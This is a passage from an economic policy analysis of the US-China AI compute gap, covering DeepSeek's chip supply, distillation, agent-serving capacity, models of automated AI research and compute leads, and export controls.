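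The effects of chip scarcity are clearer in DeepSeek's later models. DeepSeek adapted V4, previewed in April 2026, to Huawei's chips, which Baptista, Wang and Che (2026) contrast with its past reliance on Nvidia in *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines a leaked transcript of an investor meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham calculates that these could plausibly run DeepSeek's services and do much of the refining of its models after their initial training. He found no proof that DeepSeek did V4's initial training on Huawei chips, and thinks it still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs. Anthropic cites government and media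 reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips banned from sale to China.

DeepSeek is still very efficient. In July 2026 it updated the small version of V4 without changing the model's design or size, and said that further training alone had made it score well above the April preview of the large version on several coding and agent benchmarks. But V4 was not the surprise that R1 had been. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek Previews AI Model to Run on Huawei Chips* (2026), DeepSeek claimed that V4 trailed only one Google model in world knowledge, while CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier overall.

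Liang himself blames the shortage of compute. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told investors, according to minutes described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He was raising money at the time, so he had a reason to present DeepSeek's problem as one that money could help solve. But he apparently did not mean the remarks for the public. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended the funding round days after comments widely attributed to him spread online.

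### Distillation

In the Pilz model, developers have only the capabilities they train themselves. Distillation violates that assumption. The follower sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A leader may spend enormous amounts of compute having a model try problems repeatedly until it finds reasoning that works. The follower gets that reasoning without having to do the search itself.

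DeepSeek's R1 paper (2025) gives a good indication of how much a developer can save by training on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by large-scale trial and error, and it scored 47% on a well-known math contest. Another copy of the same model, trained on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, scored 73%. If each example were 10,000 tokens long, buying the full set from a competitor at $10 per million tokens would cost $80,000.

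The DeepSeek team pointed out that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more trial-and-error training. A follower that relied entirely on distillation would always be behind, because it could start only after the leader had made a better model available. It would also need its own compute. Anthropic writes that Chinese developers need some minimum amount of compute to distill effectively, and that stricter chip controls would therefore hamper distillation too.

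It is hard to establish how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. Anthropic says these developers have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. It adds that an article in Chinese state-owned media called distillation a "back door" on which the country's AI companies depend, and that a former ByteDance researcher described it as a way to avoid building one's own data pipeline. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. All three companies compete with Chinese developers, and only they can see the suspicious traffic on their systems.

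DeepSeek denies that it built its models this way. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, the company said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the training data for V3's base model. It conceded that some of the web pages it used contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it for R1. The denial covers only one company and one generation of models.

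Distillation could account for much of the unexplained factor of three or more by which Chinese developers outperform what their compute would predict. If so, how much the lead shrinks depends partly on what the leader does. A company that sells access to its best model gives rivals outputs they can train on, even if its terms of service forbid it. The company could keep the model for internal use and give up the revenue, or try to detect and block suspicious accounts. Neither measure would stop followers from finding efficiency gains by themselves.

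### Whether scarcity drives innovation

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China's researchers come up with extremely smart algorithms because their compute is limited. Fortune (2026), which quotes him, adds that having to use less compute also allowed Chinese companies to cut their prices. Huang has an interest in making this argument because Nvidia loses sales to the export controls, but it is plausible, since people who can't buy more of something look for ways to use less of it.

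There is good evidence that scarcity changes what researchers work on. Jin and colleagues find that after the October 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, toward topics such as compressing models and running them efficiently. They also looked at forks, the personal copies programmers make of public software projects. Around major American policy events, language-model projects associated with China each gained an extra 0.143 forks a week, or about one every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 a week for American projects.

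Jin and colleagues present these as associations, and the timing makes it hard to tell whether the controls caused them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and interest in language models rose everywhere. Forks also measure interest in open software rather than efficiency. Most of the research topics concern running and adapting models cheaply, which does little to help a developer train a better model than the leader's.

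Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, each with less memory than an H800. Cunningham describes how the design works within those limits. The model uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, looks up common word patterns instead of computing them, and was split across the chips in six different ways. Meituan says a special arrangement of the network sped up training by about 30%. These techniques are ingenious, but better chips would have made some of them unnecessary. LongCat 2.0 performs like the smaller, cheaper American models.

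Scarcity helps the follower only if the extra efficiency it prompts outweighs the missing chips. Suppose that without chip controls, a developer's compute would have grown 3.3-fold a year, like the world's total, and its efficiency 3.5-fold. If controls hold its compute growth to twofold, its efficiency would have to grow 5.8-fold a year to compensate. Nothing in the available data suggests that Chinese developers have improved their efficiency that much faster than others. In the estimates by Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek's efficiency was not exceptional.

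Anthropic replies that better algorithms make compute more valuable but cannot replace it, since developers need chips to find and test those algorithms. This is mostly right as a description of the past decade, although DeepSeek's V3 shows that a developer with a few thousand good chips can contribute methods that other developers want. The larger problem for the follower is that the leader can use those methods too. DeepSeek published how V3 worked, and American companies were free to use the same techniques on many times as many chips.

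## Compute for training and compute for running models

A follower that matches the leader's best model, whether through efficient methods or distillation, still needs chips to run it. Lennart Heim, who studies compute and AI policy, argued in a May 2025 RAND commentary that America's real advantage is its capacity to run models. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought this would matter less than people feared because the United States could run far more copies.

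Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make a flagship product as good as a rival's with ten lines, but it can't make as many or try out as many new products. Training a single model takes a limited amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Running models, however, can use as many chips as there is work for. Heim therefore treats AI systems as virtual employees and reasons that a country with about ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many, in fields from logistics to AI research. He expects the extra output to compound into a broader economic advantage.

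The factor of ten is approximate. The commentary's chart gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4, and later counts range from 6 to 14. Heim predicted parity too early, since CAISI still put leading Chinese models six to eight months behind in 2026. That lag strengthens his conclusion, because extra copies of a weaker model are of little use on tasks it can't complete.

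### How developers divide their compute

The best data on how AI developers divide compute between R&D and inference are for OpenAI. Epoch AI's figures imply that in 2024 R&D took roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending and inference took the rest. Most of the R&D spending went to experiments, and the final training runs of released models took only about 7% of all compute spending. In 2025 the split between R&D and inference was roughly even.

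OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025. If the spending shares also apply to the chips it had at the end of each year, its R&D compute tripled while its inference compute grew more than eightfold, to about 0.87 million H100e. These numbers leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks those might add around 25% to OpenAI's total, which would raise inference's share to about 60%.

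### Why the boundary has blurred

For the first chatbots, training largely determined how good a model was, and inference compute determined how many people could use it. Reasoning models changed this because they give better answers when they run for longer. Two developers with identical models can now offer different quality if one can use more compute per answer. Benchmark scores tend not to reflect this difference, because a developer short of chips can still run its model at full effort on a few hundred test questions but may not be able to do so for a hundred million users.

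Training now also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating a token (a word fragment) takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation takes a quarter of the total arithmetic. If it trains on only one attempt in ten, generation takes more than three-quarters. Chips designed for running models can therefore help build them. Heim criticized the US government for letting Nvidia's H20 reach China for months despite evidence that such chips enabled new reasoning capabilities.

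Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor, use far more inference than chatbots. ITPro's *Agentic AI is spurring a ‘fundamental shift’ in cloud infrastructure consumption* cites an estimate by the research firm Signal65 that agents consume four to 15 times as many tokens. At the upper end of that range, a developer whose chatbot users all switched to agents would need about 15 times the inference capacity to serve them.

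### How many agents each side can run

Suppose two countries have equally good models. The leader has 100,000 chips for running them, and the follower has 10,000 of the same kind. The number of agents each can run at once is

agents = inference chips × share of those chips that is free × agents per chip

The AgentPerf benchmark measures the last term. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), testers replay recorded sessions of up to 200 turns in which coding agents worked on real software problems. They add agents until the hardware can no longer give each one a set speed, between 20 and 180 tokens a second. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports that, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, Nvidia's GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents and its older H200 ran 1.4.

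With GB300s on both sides, the formula gives the first four rows below.

| Case | Leader's agents | Follower's agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, all chips free | 5.75 million | 575,000 | 10 |
| Follower's model needs a third as much compute per agent | 5.75 million | 1.73 million | 3.3 |
| Customers take 80% of the leader's chips and 20% of the follower's | 1.15 million | 460,000 | 2.5 |
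| Both of these changes | 1.15 million | 1.38 million | 0.8 |
| As in the first row, but the follower's compute is in H200s | 5.75 million | 35,000 | 164 |

A threefold efficiency gain is realistic. The company doubleAI, which sells software optimization, says in *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) that it tripled the peak output of a small DeepSeek model compared with vLLM, a standard program for running models, on the same Nvidia chips. But the leader can use better software too, which would restore the ratio of 10.

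The ratio in the third row depends on which agents are counted. Agents that work for paying customers still contribute to the national economy, so the ratio remains 10 for Heim's argument about economic strength. The lower ratio applies to a developer that wants agents for its own projects. In an emergency, a company could move chips from customers to its own work, but it would lose revenue that pays for new chips.

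In the last row, the follower's 25,000 H200s still give it a tenth of the leader's peak arithmetic. The ratio is so large partly because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. But a tuning error would have to be very large to explain most of the 41-fold difference between the two chips, since their peak arithmetic differs by a factor of only 2.5.

The number of agents also depends on how fast each one must be. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 49,000 tokens a second in total but only 32 for each user. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second and the total fell to about 800. A country with spare capacity can choose between many slow agents and fewer fast ones, which matters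 for work whose steps must be done in order.

### Why the gap depends on the workload

A model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the prompt, many tokens at a time, and the speed of this stage depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, rereading its parameters from memory for each token.

Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters per token, stored at one byte each, and a chip can read 8 trillion bytes a second. The chip can generate at most 160 tokens a second for a single user. This takes about 16 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of the capacity of a chip that can do 5,000 trillion. To use more of that capacity, developers serve many users together, so that each reading of the parameters produces one token for each user.

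Each user's session also needs its own memory, because the chip stores intermediate results for everything the model has read so far. With agents, these results can cover more than 100,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis describes agent inference as a whole-system problem because long sessions fill the fast memory and developers have to move the overflow to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. Nexithon Technologies reports a test by two infrastructure companies, WEKA and Nebius, in which eight Nvidia chips served 512 coding sessions. Without extra storage, 60% of the compute used to read prompts went to text the system had already processed. Adding shared drives raised output 3.7-fold.

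Chinese chips lag least in the writing stage. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but only twice the memory speed. If arithmetic alone limits reading and memory speed alone limits writing, a job that spends half its time on a B300 reading input and half writing output would take about 4.4 times as long on a 950DT. If writing takes 90% of the B300's time instead, the job would take only about 2.5 times as long on a 950DT.

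Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, and that Nvidia's chips will have roughly 25 times as much total arithmetic capacity. If every Huawei chip were a 950DT and every Nvidia chip a B300, Nvidia would still have eight times as much total memory bandwidth. Only a minority of Huawei's chips are 950DTs, so the actual gap is probably larger.

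The Chinese developer MiniMax claims that its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens a second on each Huawei Ascend 950DT, as many as rival models produce on a GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The comparison is between different models, and a model that needs less computing per token will be faster on any chip, so M4 might well run faster still on a GB300. The claim does suggest that a developer can design a model around weak hardware, in this case partly by moving stored session data to solid-state drives.

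Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, tries to measure such differences directly. It compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by arithmetic, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index puts a GB300 at about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running agents, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Links between chips explain some of this gap, since GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of nearly identical chips in groups of eight.

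Li combines this index with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of 8-bit compute supported on average about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A country that kept its share of the world's H100e but added only older kinds of chips would have lost almost half its share of agent capacity.

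Counting each H20 as a full H100 put the American lead over China at the end of 2025 at about 5 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, but that estimate assumed Nvidia's newer chips had improved no more for inference than for arithmetic. If a fifth of America's 15 million H100e was in GB300 racks by then, those 1.2 million chips would run as many agents as 30 million H100s. The American total would rise to the equivalent of 42 million H100s, about 14 times China's 3.1 million.

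The one-fifth share is an assumption, and H20s may run agents better than H100s, which would reduce the ratio. For ordinary chatbots, the American lead is probably smaller than H100e totals suggest, but for agents it could be larger.

### What Chinese developers can serve

In September 2026, Shilov reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had postponed global sales of its AI chips. This supports Heim's claim that scarce compute would limit China's ability to export advanced AI chips. Compute is scarce partly because Huawei has a limited supply of memory.

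At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 870 H100e of inference compute per million users. If China's largest developer had 0.3 to 0.7 million H100e and used half of it for inference, it could serve 170 to 400 million people at home and abroad with the same compute per user. A more efficient model or a large supply of H20s would raise that number, and heavy use of agents would lower it.

DeepSeek looks more constrained. Its reported allocation of Huawei chips is equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. If those chips matched the performance of about 4,000 GB300s on the AgentPerf test, they could run about 230,000 coding agents at once. That may be enough for a chatbot service, since most people use one for only a few minutes a day, but it is very little for a company that wants to supply agents to the world's programmers. DeepSeek also has some Nvidia hardware, which this estimate leaves out.

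American developers are short of chips too. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% during 2026, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. A shortage alone therefore doesn't prove that a developer has fallen behind. But American companies can buy most of what the world's best chipmakers produce, while Chinese companies depend on Huawei, other domestic suppliers and whatever foreign chips they can still get.

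### Open weights and adoption

A Chinese developer can partly avoid this limit by releasing an open-weight model, because it needs no chips of its own to serve users who run the model on other companies' hardware. The model can then run abroad on better chips than its developer can legally buy. Enough users already do this that hardware companies compete for their business. Artificial Analysis chose DeepSeek V4 Pro for its first AgentPerf results, and Nvidia submitted tuned configurations for running it. WEKA and Nebius used the same model in their storage test.

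Nobody knows how much of the world's compute runs Chinese models, but the potential supply is large. At the end of 2025, roughly 10 million H100e of running compute was available to users other than the five biggest American developers. Epoch AI lists open-weight models among its likely uses. If 5% of it ran Chinese models, that would be 0.5 million H100e, about as much as China's largest developer may have had in total.

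Wide adoption can also outweigh a larger fleet because extra agents are less useful than the first ones, which companies would presumably assign to the most valuable tasks. If output grew with the square root of the number of agents, ten times as many would produce only 3.2 times as much, and a follower whose businesses got three times as much value from each agent would nearly match the leader. Heim partly anticipates this, saying that the American advantage has to be used strategically and that leadership may depend on integrating AI throughout the economy. His estimate of ten times as many AI workers is based on what the hardware would allow, which could differ greatly from what employers do with it.

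Open weights help a Chinese developer much less with building its next model. Foreign companies that run DeepSeek's models decide what work those models do, keep most of the revenue, and can switch to another model at any time. DeepSeek gains users and influence, and it may get useful improvements from outside programmers. But for training, experiments and agents that do AI research, it can use only the chips it owns, rents or borrows.

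## Compute as the size of an automated AI research workforce

A country short of chips can still have excellent researchers. AI Futures Project supposes, for the sake of argument, that China ends up with two to four times as much AI talent as the United States, which would offset part of its shortage of compute. But this advantage lasts only until AI models can do the research. After that, a developer's chips determine both how many researchers it has and how many experiments they can run, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has fewer of both.

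### How many AI researchers a developer could run

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI system that can fully replace a human AI researcher. The number of copies a developer can run at once is

AI researchers = algorithmic efficiency × inference compute ÷ compute per researcher

Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 and rises as the developer learns to run an equally good model on less compute. If it triples in a year, the workforce triples too, without any new chips.

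No such system exists yet, so the compute each one would need is a guess. The coding agents in the AgentPerf benchmark are a rough stand-in. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model, one agent used about 0.7 H100e on Nvidia's older H200 chips and about 0.04 H100e on its GB300s. The table is calculated as if OpenAI and China's largest developer each used a quarter of their end-of-2025 compute to run AI researchers.

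| | H100e for AI researchers | Researchers if all chips are H200s | Researchers if all chips are GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 435,000 | 610,000 | 10 million |
| Largest Chinese developer | 75,000–175,000 | 105,000–245,000 | 1.7–4 million |

These counts are probably much too high. A frontier model may need more compute than DeepSeek's, and an agent working on a hard problem may try many approaches in parallel. If each researcher needed a hundred times as much compute, OpenAI would have between 6,000 and 100,000 of them. They would work around the clock, though, which is about four times the hours of a person with a 40-hour week. The ratio between the two developers' workforces is between 2.5 and 6 however much compute each researcher needs, as long as both developers have the same kinds of chips and equally efficient models.

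### How researchers and experiments combine

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu describe algorithmic progress with a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. In words, it is

rate of progress = constant × (current efficiency)^φ × (research effort)^λ

Research effort combines two inputs, labor (human and AI) and experiment compute. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new discoveries. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Ten times the effort brings ten times the progress if λ is 1, but only 3.2 times if λ is 0.5.

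The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is high if extra researchers can make up for missing chips by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. It is low if every idea needs a large test, because extra researchers then wait for chips. If σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion, like drivers and trucks. Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

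The next table shows how much more research effort a leader gets from ten times the follower's compute, with labor and experiments weighted equally.

| Who does the research | σ = 2.6 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staffs of equal size | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| AI researchers, equally efficient on both sides | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI researchers, but the follower's need a tenth of the compute | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

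If the leader has ten times the compute but the same number of human researchers, it can run ten times the experiments but has no extra people to plan them, so its research advantage is well below tenfold. When AI does all the research, the leader has ten times the research labor as well as ten times the experiments, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, no longer matters. Automation therefore makes a compute lead more valuable for research than it is today, even if both sides speed up.

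In the last row, the follower has much better software, so it can run as many researchers as the leader. This nearly closes the gap if researchers can replace experiments, but helps much less if they can't. Scarce experiment compute, a common reason for doubting that AI research will take off, would also make a compute lead harder to overcome.

Better algorithms enlarge the workforce more easily than they relieve this shortage. Whitfill and Wu point out that an efficiency gain makes experiments and frontier models more powerful in the same proportion, so a developer can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. The developer could move chips from its automated researchers to its experiments, but if the two uses started with equal compute, this could at most double its experiment compute.

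### How tight the bottleneck is

In AI Futures Project's model, a workforce a thousand times larger speeds up progress only 25-fold if experiment compute stays the same. For the same change, the formula with equal weights gives a twofold speed-up if σ is 0.5, 32-fold if it is 1, and about 330-fold if it is 2.6. The model's result is therefore close to the formula's result for σ = 1.

AI Futures Project also supports its estimate by noting that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. But if σ is 1 and a company spends its money well, a six-to-one split means that a thousandfold larger workforce would speed up research only 2.7-fold. OpenAI's budget is weak evidence either way, since much of its compute serves customers.

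Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If compute can easily replace labor, developers should then have bought much more compute per employee, and they did. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more research compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58.

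They then repeated the estimate with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. Each operation had become cheaper, but frontier models had grown so fast that an experiment close to their size had become more expensive, even relative to wages. Developers still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without such experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

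The two estimates have opposite implications for takeoff. If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips eventually achieves almost nothing, and an intelligence explosion is possible only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a φ implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion on existing chips is at least possible.

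Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of frontier models to the first regression should not have changed its result, but the result changed completely. The second estimate has a worse data problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' experiment compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

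### Evidence from 2026

These data end before AI did much AI research. In early 2026, observers still disagreed about how much automating AI research would speed up progress. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, described some who expected full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who saw a mundane extension of existing tools.

The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no payment from developers but gets free access to their models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year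 as in the previous two. METR did not find that a shortage of compute or data was holding the company back.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and the estimate drops to 1.4-fold if the data include other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks.

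If the doubling is real, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.) Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the pace of overall progress to double. If labor and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, this takes four to nine times as much labor. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so she guesses the figure is now about ten. Anthropic employees informally reported a 12-fold gain.

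The 12-fold figure allows a rough test of σ. With 12 times the labor and the same experiment compute, research effort rises 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, 3.5-fold if it is 1, and 5.4-fold if it is 2.6. Cotra's range of two to three suggests a σ somewhat below 1, although employees' guesses about their own productivity are weak evidence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, though he still thinks a shortage of experiment compute could slow progress later.

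However, compute for experiments may have grown. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but experiment compute is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55% of their combined effect. Taking 55% of the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

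If Tadepalli is right, part of the acceleration came from a supply of chips that followers don't have. METR studied Anthropic, which had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Even if Tadepalli is wrong, a developer with a tenth of that could run into a shortage that Anthropic has not yet noticed.

Faster coding is a poor measure of faster research. Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold by mid-2026. In a note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that if coding and the rest of research are strong complements, AI must have sped up coding at least 23-fold, and researchers must have spent most of the time saved on other work. If the two aren't strong complements, he argues, the speed-up could be much smaller. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

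Human judgment also remains scarce. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured how long the tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate would take a skilled person. This length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

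As long as people have to choose the goals, a million AI agents contribute less than a million researchers would. Extra chips let a developer pursue more of its staff's ideas, but the returns diminish once it has tried the best ones. A trailing developer with good researchers therefore keeps some of its advantage in talent until AI can also choose research directions.

### Whether cheap experiments would let a follower keep up

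Many useful discoveries may not need much compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Half of the innovations would have been possible even if every developer had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

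China's largest developer is far from that limit. It has 0.3 million H100e, enough for more than 37,000 groups of eight H100s. The resources required for the innovations that did need significant resources doubled each year, but the world's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, so a follower could keep up even if its compute grew somewhat more slowly than the world's.

But Barnett counted innovations, and half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that the changes behind most past efficiency gains helped large training runs far more than small ones. A developer may be able to invent such a method on a few chips but not to tell how valuable it is. Whitfill and Wu's equation accounts for this problem with a factor for how well small experiments predict results at full scale. If a test a thousandth of the size of a frontier run is informative enough,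 a developer can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. Automated researchers might become better than people at predicting full-scale results from small tests, but the leader would benefit from that too.

Experiments that need little compute also help a follower less once AI does the research. A company with as many good people as the leader could nearly keep up if it needed only a few chips to test their ideas. But if its researchers also run on chips, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips has a tenth as many researchers, however little compute the tests need. It could then keep up only if additional researchers add little. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold advantage in researchers and experiments brings 3.2 times the progress, and if λ is 0.25, only 1.8 times. The leader could avoid some duplicated work by running fewer researchers at higher speed. Cotra makes a similar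 distinction when she compares Anthropic's gain to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than a team of ten.

### When a compute lead compounds

Anthropic's claim that a compute lead grows into an algorithmic lead is plausible, and the effect should get stronger as models help build their successors. But the gap keeps widening only if the feedback is strong enough and the leader can keep its discoveries from its rivals.

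*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines the strength of the feedback as the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, with compute held fixed. This measure includes both the effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones and the help that better models give researchers. Percentage growth slows if the strength is below 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and accelerates without more chips if it is above 1.

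Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute, both start with the same algorithms, and neither gets more chips. At first, the leader's efficiency grows at a rate of threefold a year. With the same algorithms, the follower progresses a third as fast, about what a λ of 0.5 implies. If no methods leak, the leader's advantage in effective compute changes as follows.

| Feedback strength | At the start | After 12 months | After 18 months | Eventually |
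|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 17 | 20 | approaches 90 |
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 30 | grows without limit |
| 1.5 | 10 | 33 | 170 | leader's growth runs away after 22 months |

No real technology improves infinitely in 22 months, so the last row shows only that small differences in feedback can lead to very different outcomes. In every row, the follower needs three years to make the progress the leader makes in one. Without leaks, the lead measured in time therefore keeps growing even when discoveries get harder.

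In September 2026 the feedback was probably still below 1, too weak for acceleration to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. It estimates that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and that it has been increasing. At 14 index points a year, a 9% gain per point makes researchers 3.3 times as productive after one year, while a 15% gain would make them about seven times as productive. Davidson takes METR's assessment, published two months later, as evidence that better models add more research labor than he had thought.

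By these figures, a better model also adds to the leader's research today. Claude Fable 5 scored five points above Kimi K3, so at 9% per point, researchers using Fable 5 would be about 1.5 times as productive as those using K3. This gain would be in addition to any advantage in the number of agents and experiments.

Leaks change the result more than feedback does. If the follower copies each of the leader's methods after six months and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the leader's algorithms stay 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's, and a tenfold advantage in chips becomes a 17-fold advantage in effective compute. If AI doubles the pace, so that efficiency grows ninefold a year, the same delay makes the leader's algorithms three times as efficient and raises its advantage in effective compute to 30-fold. If discoveries become rare, the follower catches up on methods and the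 advantage falls back to tenfold. It falls below tenfold if the follower also finds methods that the leader fails to copy.

Faster research can therefore increase the capability gap while shortening the time lead. If both sides' chips also grow 3.3-fold a year, the 17-fold ratio corresponds to a lead of about 15 months, while the 30-fold ratio corresponds to a lead of only 12 months because progress is faster.

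Copying finished models has a more limited effect. If the follower steals the leader's best model, its AI researchers become as good as the leader's, but it can still run only a tenth as many researchers and a tenth as many experiments. The leader would soon pull ahead again, so the follower would have to keep stealing.

The leader can partly control how long its methods take to leak. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," so it evidently believes that its methods are valuable to rivals and at least partly secret. AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security, but doubts that leaks will stop entirely, because researchers would quit if their employers isolated them on a military base and took away their phones. Automated researchers can't quit, so secrecy might become easier as they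 replace people.

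## What the export controls restrict and how much gets through

If AI systems take over AI research, a follower's progress will depend even more on its supply of chips, which American export controls are meant to limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues the controls, has changed them repeatedly since 2022. They now cover finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory, chip-making tools, foundry services and, since November 2026, the remote use of chips in foreign data centers.

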